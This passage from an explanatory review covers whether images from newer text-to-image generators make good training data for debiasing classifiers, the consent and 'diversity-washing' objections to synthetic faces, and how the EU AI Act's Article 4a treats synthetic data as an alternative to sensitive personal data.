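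| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest model gave the best result and the newest, Qwen-Image, gave the worst, although Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than version 2.1, which scored 30.5%. The high scores in the last column show that the classifiers learned the generated images well, so poor training does not explain the decline. The generated images were too uniform to prepare the classifiers for real photographs.

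Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this uniformity with coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in CLIP's embedding space. Generators with higher coverage tended to produce better training data. Many of the newer models repeatedly made similar pictures, with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background.

Texture was another problem. When the researchers converted all images to depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, the gap between real and generated training data narrowed. The gap was wider for a classifier limited to small patches of each image. Compression inside the generators causes some of the damage to fine detail. Accuracy was still about 70.5% with real photographs that had passed through the compression stage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Flux. But when classifiers were given only the fine detail, compression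 reduced their accuracy from 51.6% to less than 38%.

Detailed prompts helped, especially with the newer models. The researchers had a language model describe real photographs and used the descriptions as prompts. This increased variety and improved shapes but hardly improved texture. But the method requires the real images that a developer may be trying to replace.

The study did not test fairness, and its newest model dates from August 2025. It still matters for debiasing because Qraitem et al. and Basu et al. both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. A developer who switches to a newer model and keeps the short prompts may get better-looking but less varied images of blond men.

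Real images may also be available from the generator's own training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which Geng and colleagues retrieved relevant photographs from the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Classifiers trained on these photographs consistently outperformed those trained on Stable Diffusion's images. Retrieval is therefore a useful baseline for any debiasing method that relies on prompts. However, it works only if the dataset is accessible and contains the rare combination, and it does not solve problems of consent.

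### Consent and real inclusion

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, object that generated images can make a dataset look diverse without including more people. They call this diversity-washing. One of their examples is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 computer-generated faces based on scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans are of Black men, and even fewer are of Black women. If each scan were used for the same number of faces, about 5,900 would come from those 30 men. Software can change their hair, expressions and clothes, but it cannot show how Black men's faces vary beyond what it learned from the scans.

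They encountered a related problem when one of them used commercial software to create faces for testing face recognition. With race set to random, the software still produced mostly white men and women. The dataset had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but the software offered too few variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

Their other concern is consent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on data that they collected deceptively. To enforce such an order, officials have to trace which data went into which model. If a company trains a generator on deceptively collected photographs and then trains a classifier on the generator's output, the link between the photographs and the classifier is harder to prove. The people in the photographs may also lose the chance to object.

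This objection is strongest when developers use generated faces to avoid asking anyone for consent, or to present a face recognition product as fair. It is weaker when people have agreed to let their pictures be used to train a generator and the developer records where each image came from. Whitney and Norman themselves accept synthetic data made from images of people who properly consented. Even then, a balanced set of generated faces cannot show that a classifier works for the real people those faces represent.

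### Synthetic data in the EU AI Act

European law requires developers to consider synthetic data as an alternative before they use sensitive personal data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the current rule, *Article 4a*, to the EU AI Act. According to the law firm COBALT, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Providers of high-risk AI systems may process sensitive data, such as information about health and racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not work effectively. They must also protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. They must record why other data were not enough.

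Article 4a extends this permission to companies and organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use it only if the possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for bias. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the wider rules for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

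The condition makes the comparison between generated images and reweighting legally relevant. Group-DRO requires a group label for each training image, which for race or health means processing sensitive data about real people. Generated images come with the labels the developer requested. A developer who wants to use real group labels would therefore need evidence that generated images are not effective enough, such as a comparison of worst-group accuracy. Producing that evidence may require a small test set of real people with known group labels, and Article 4a covers detecting bias as well as correcting it.
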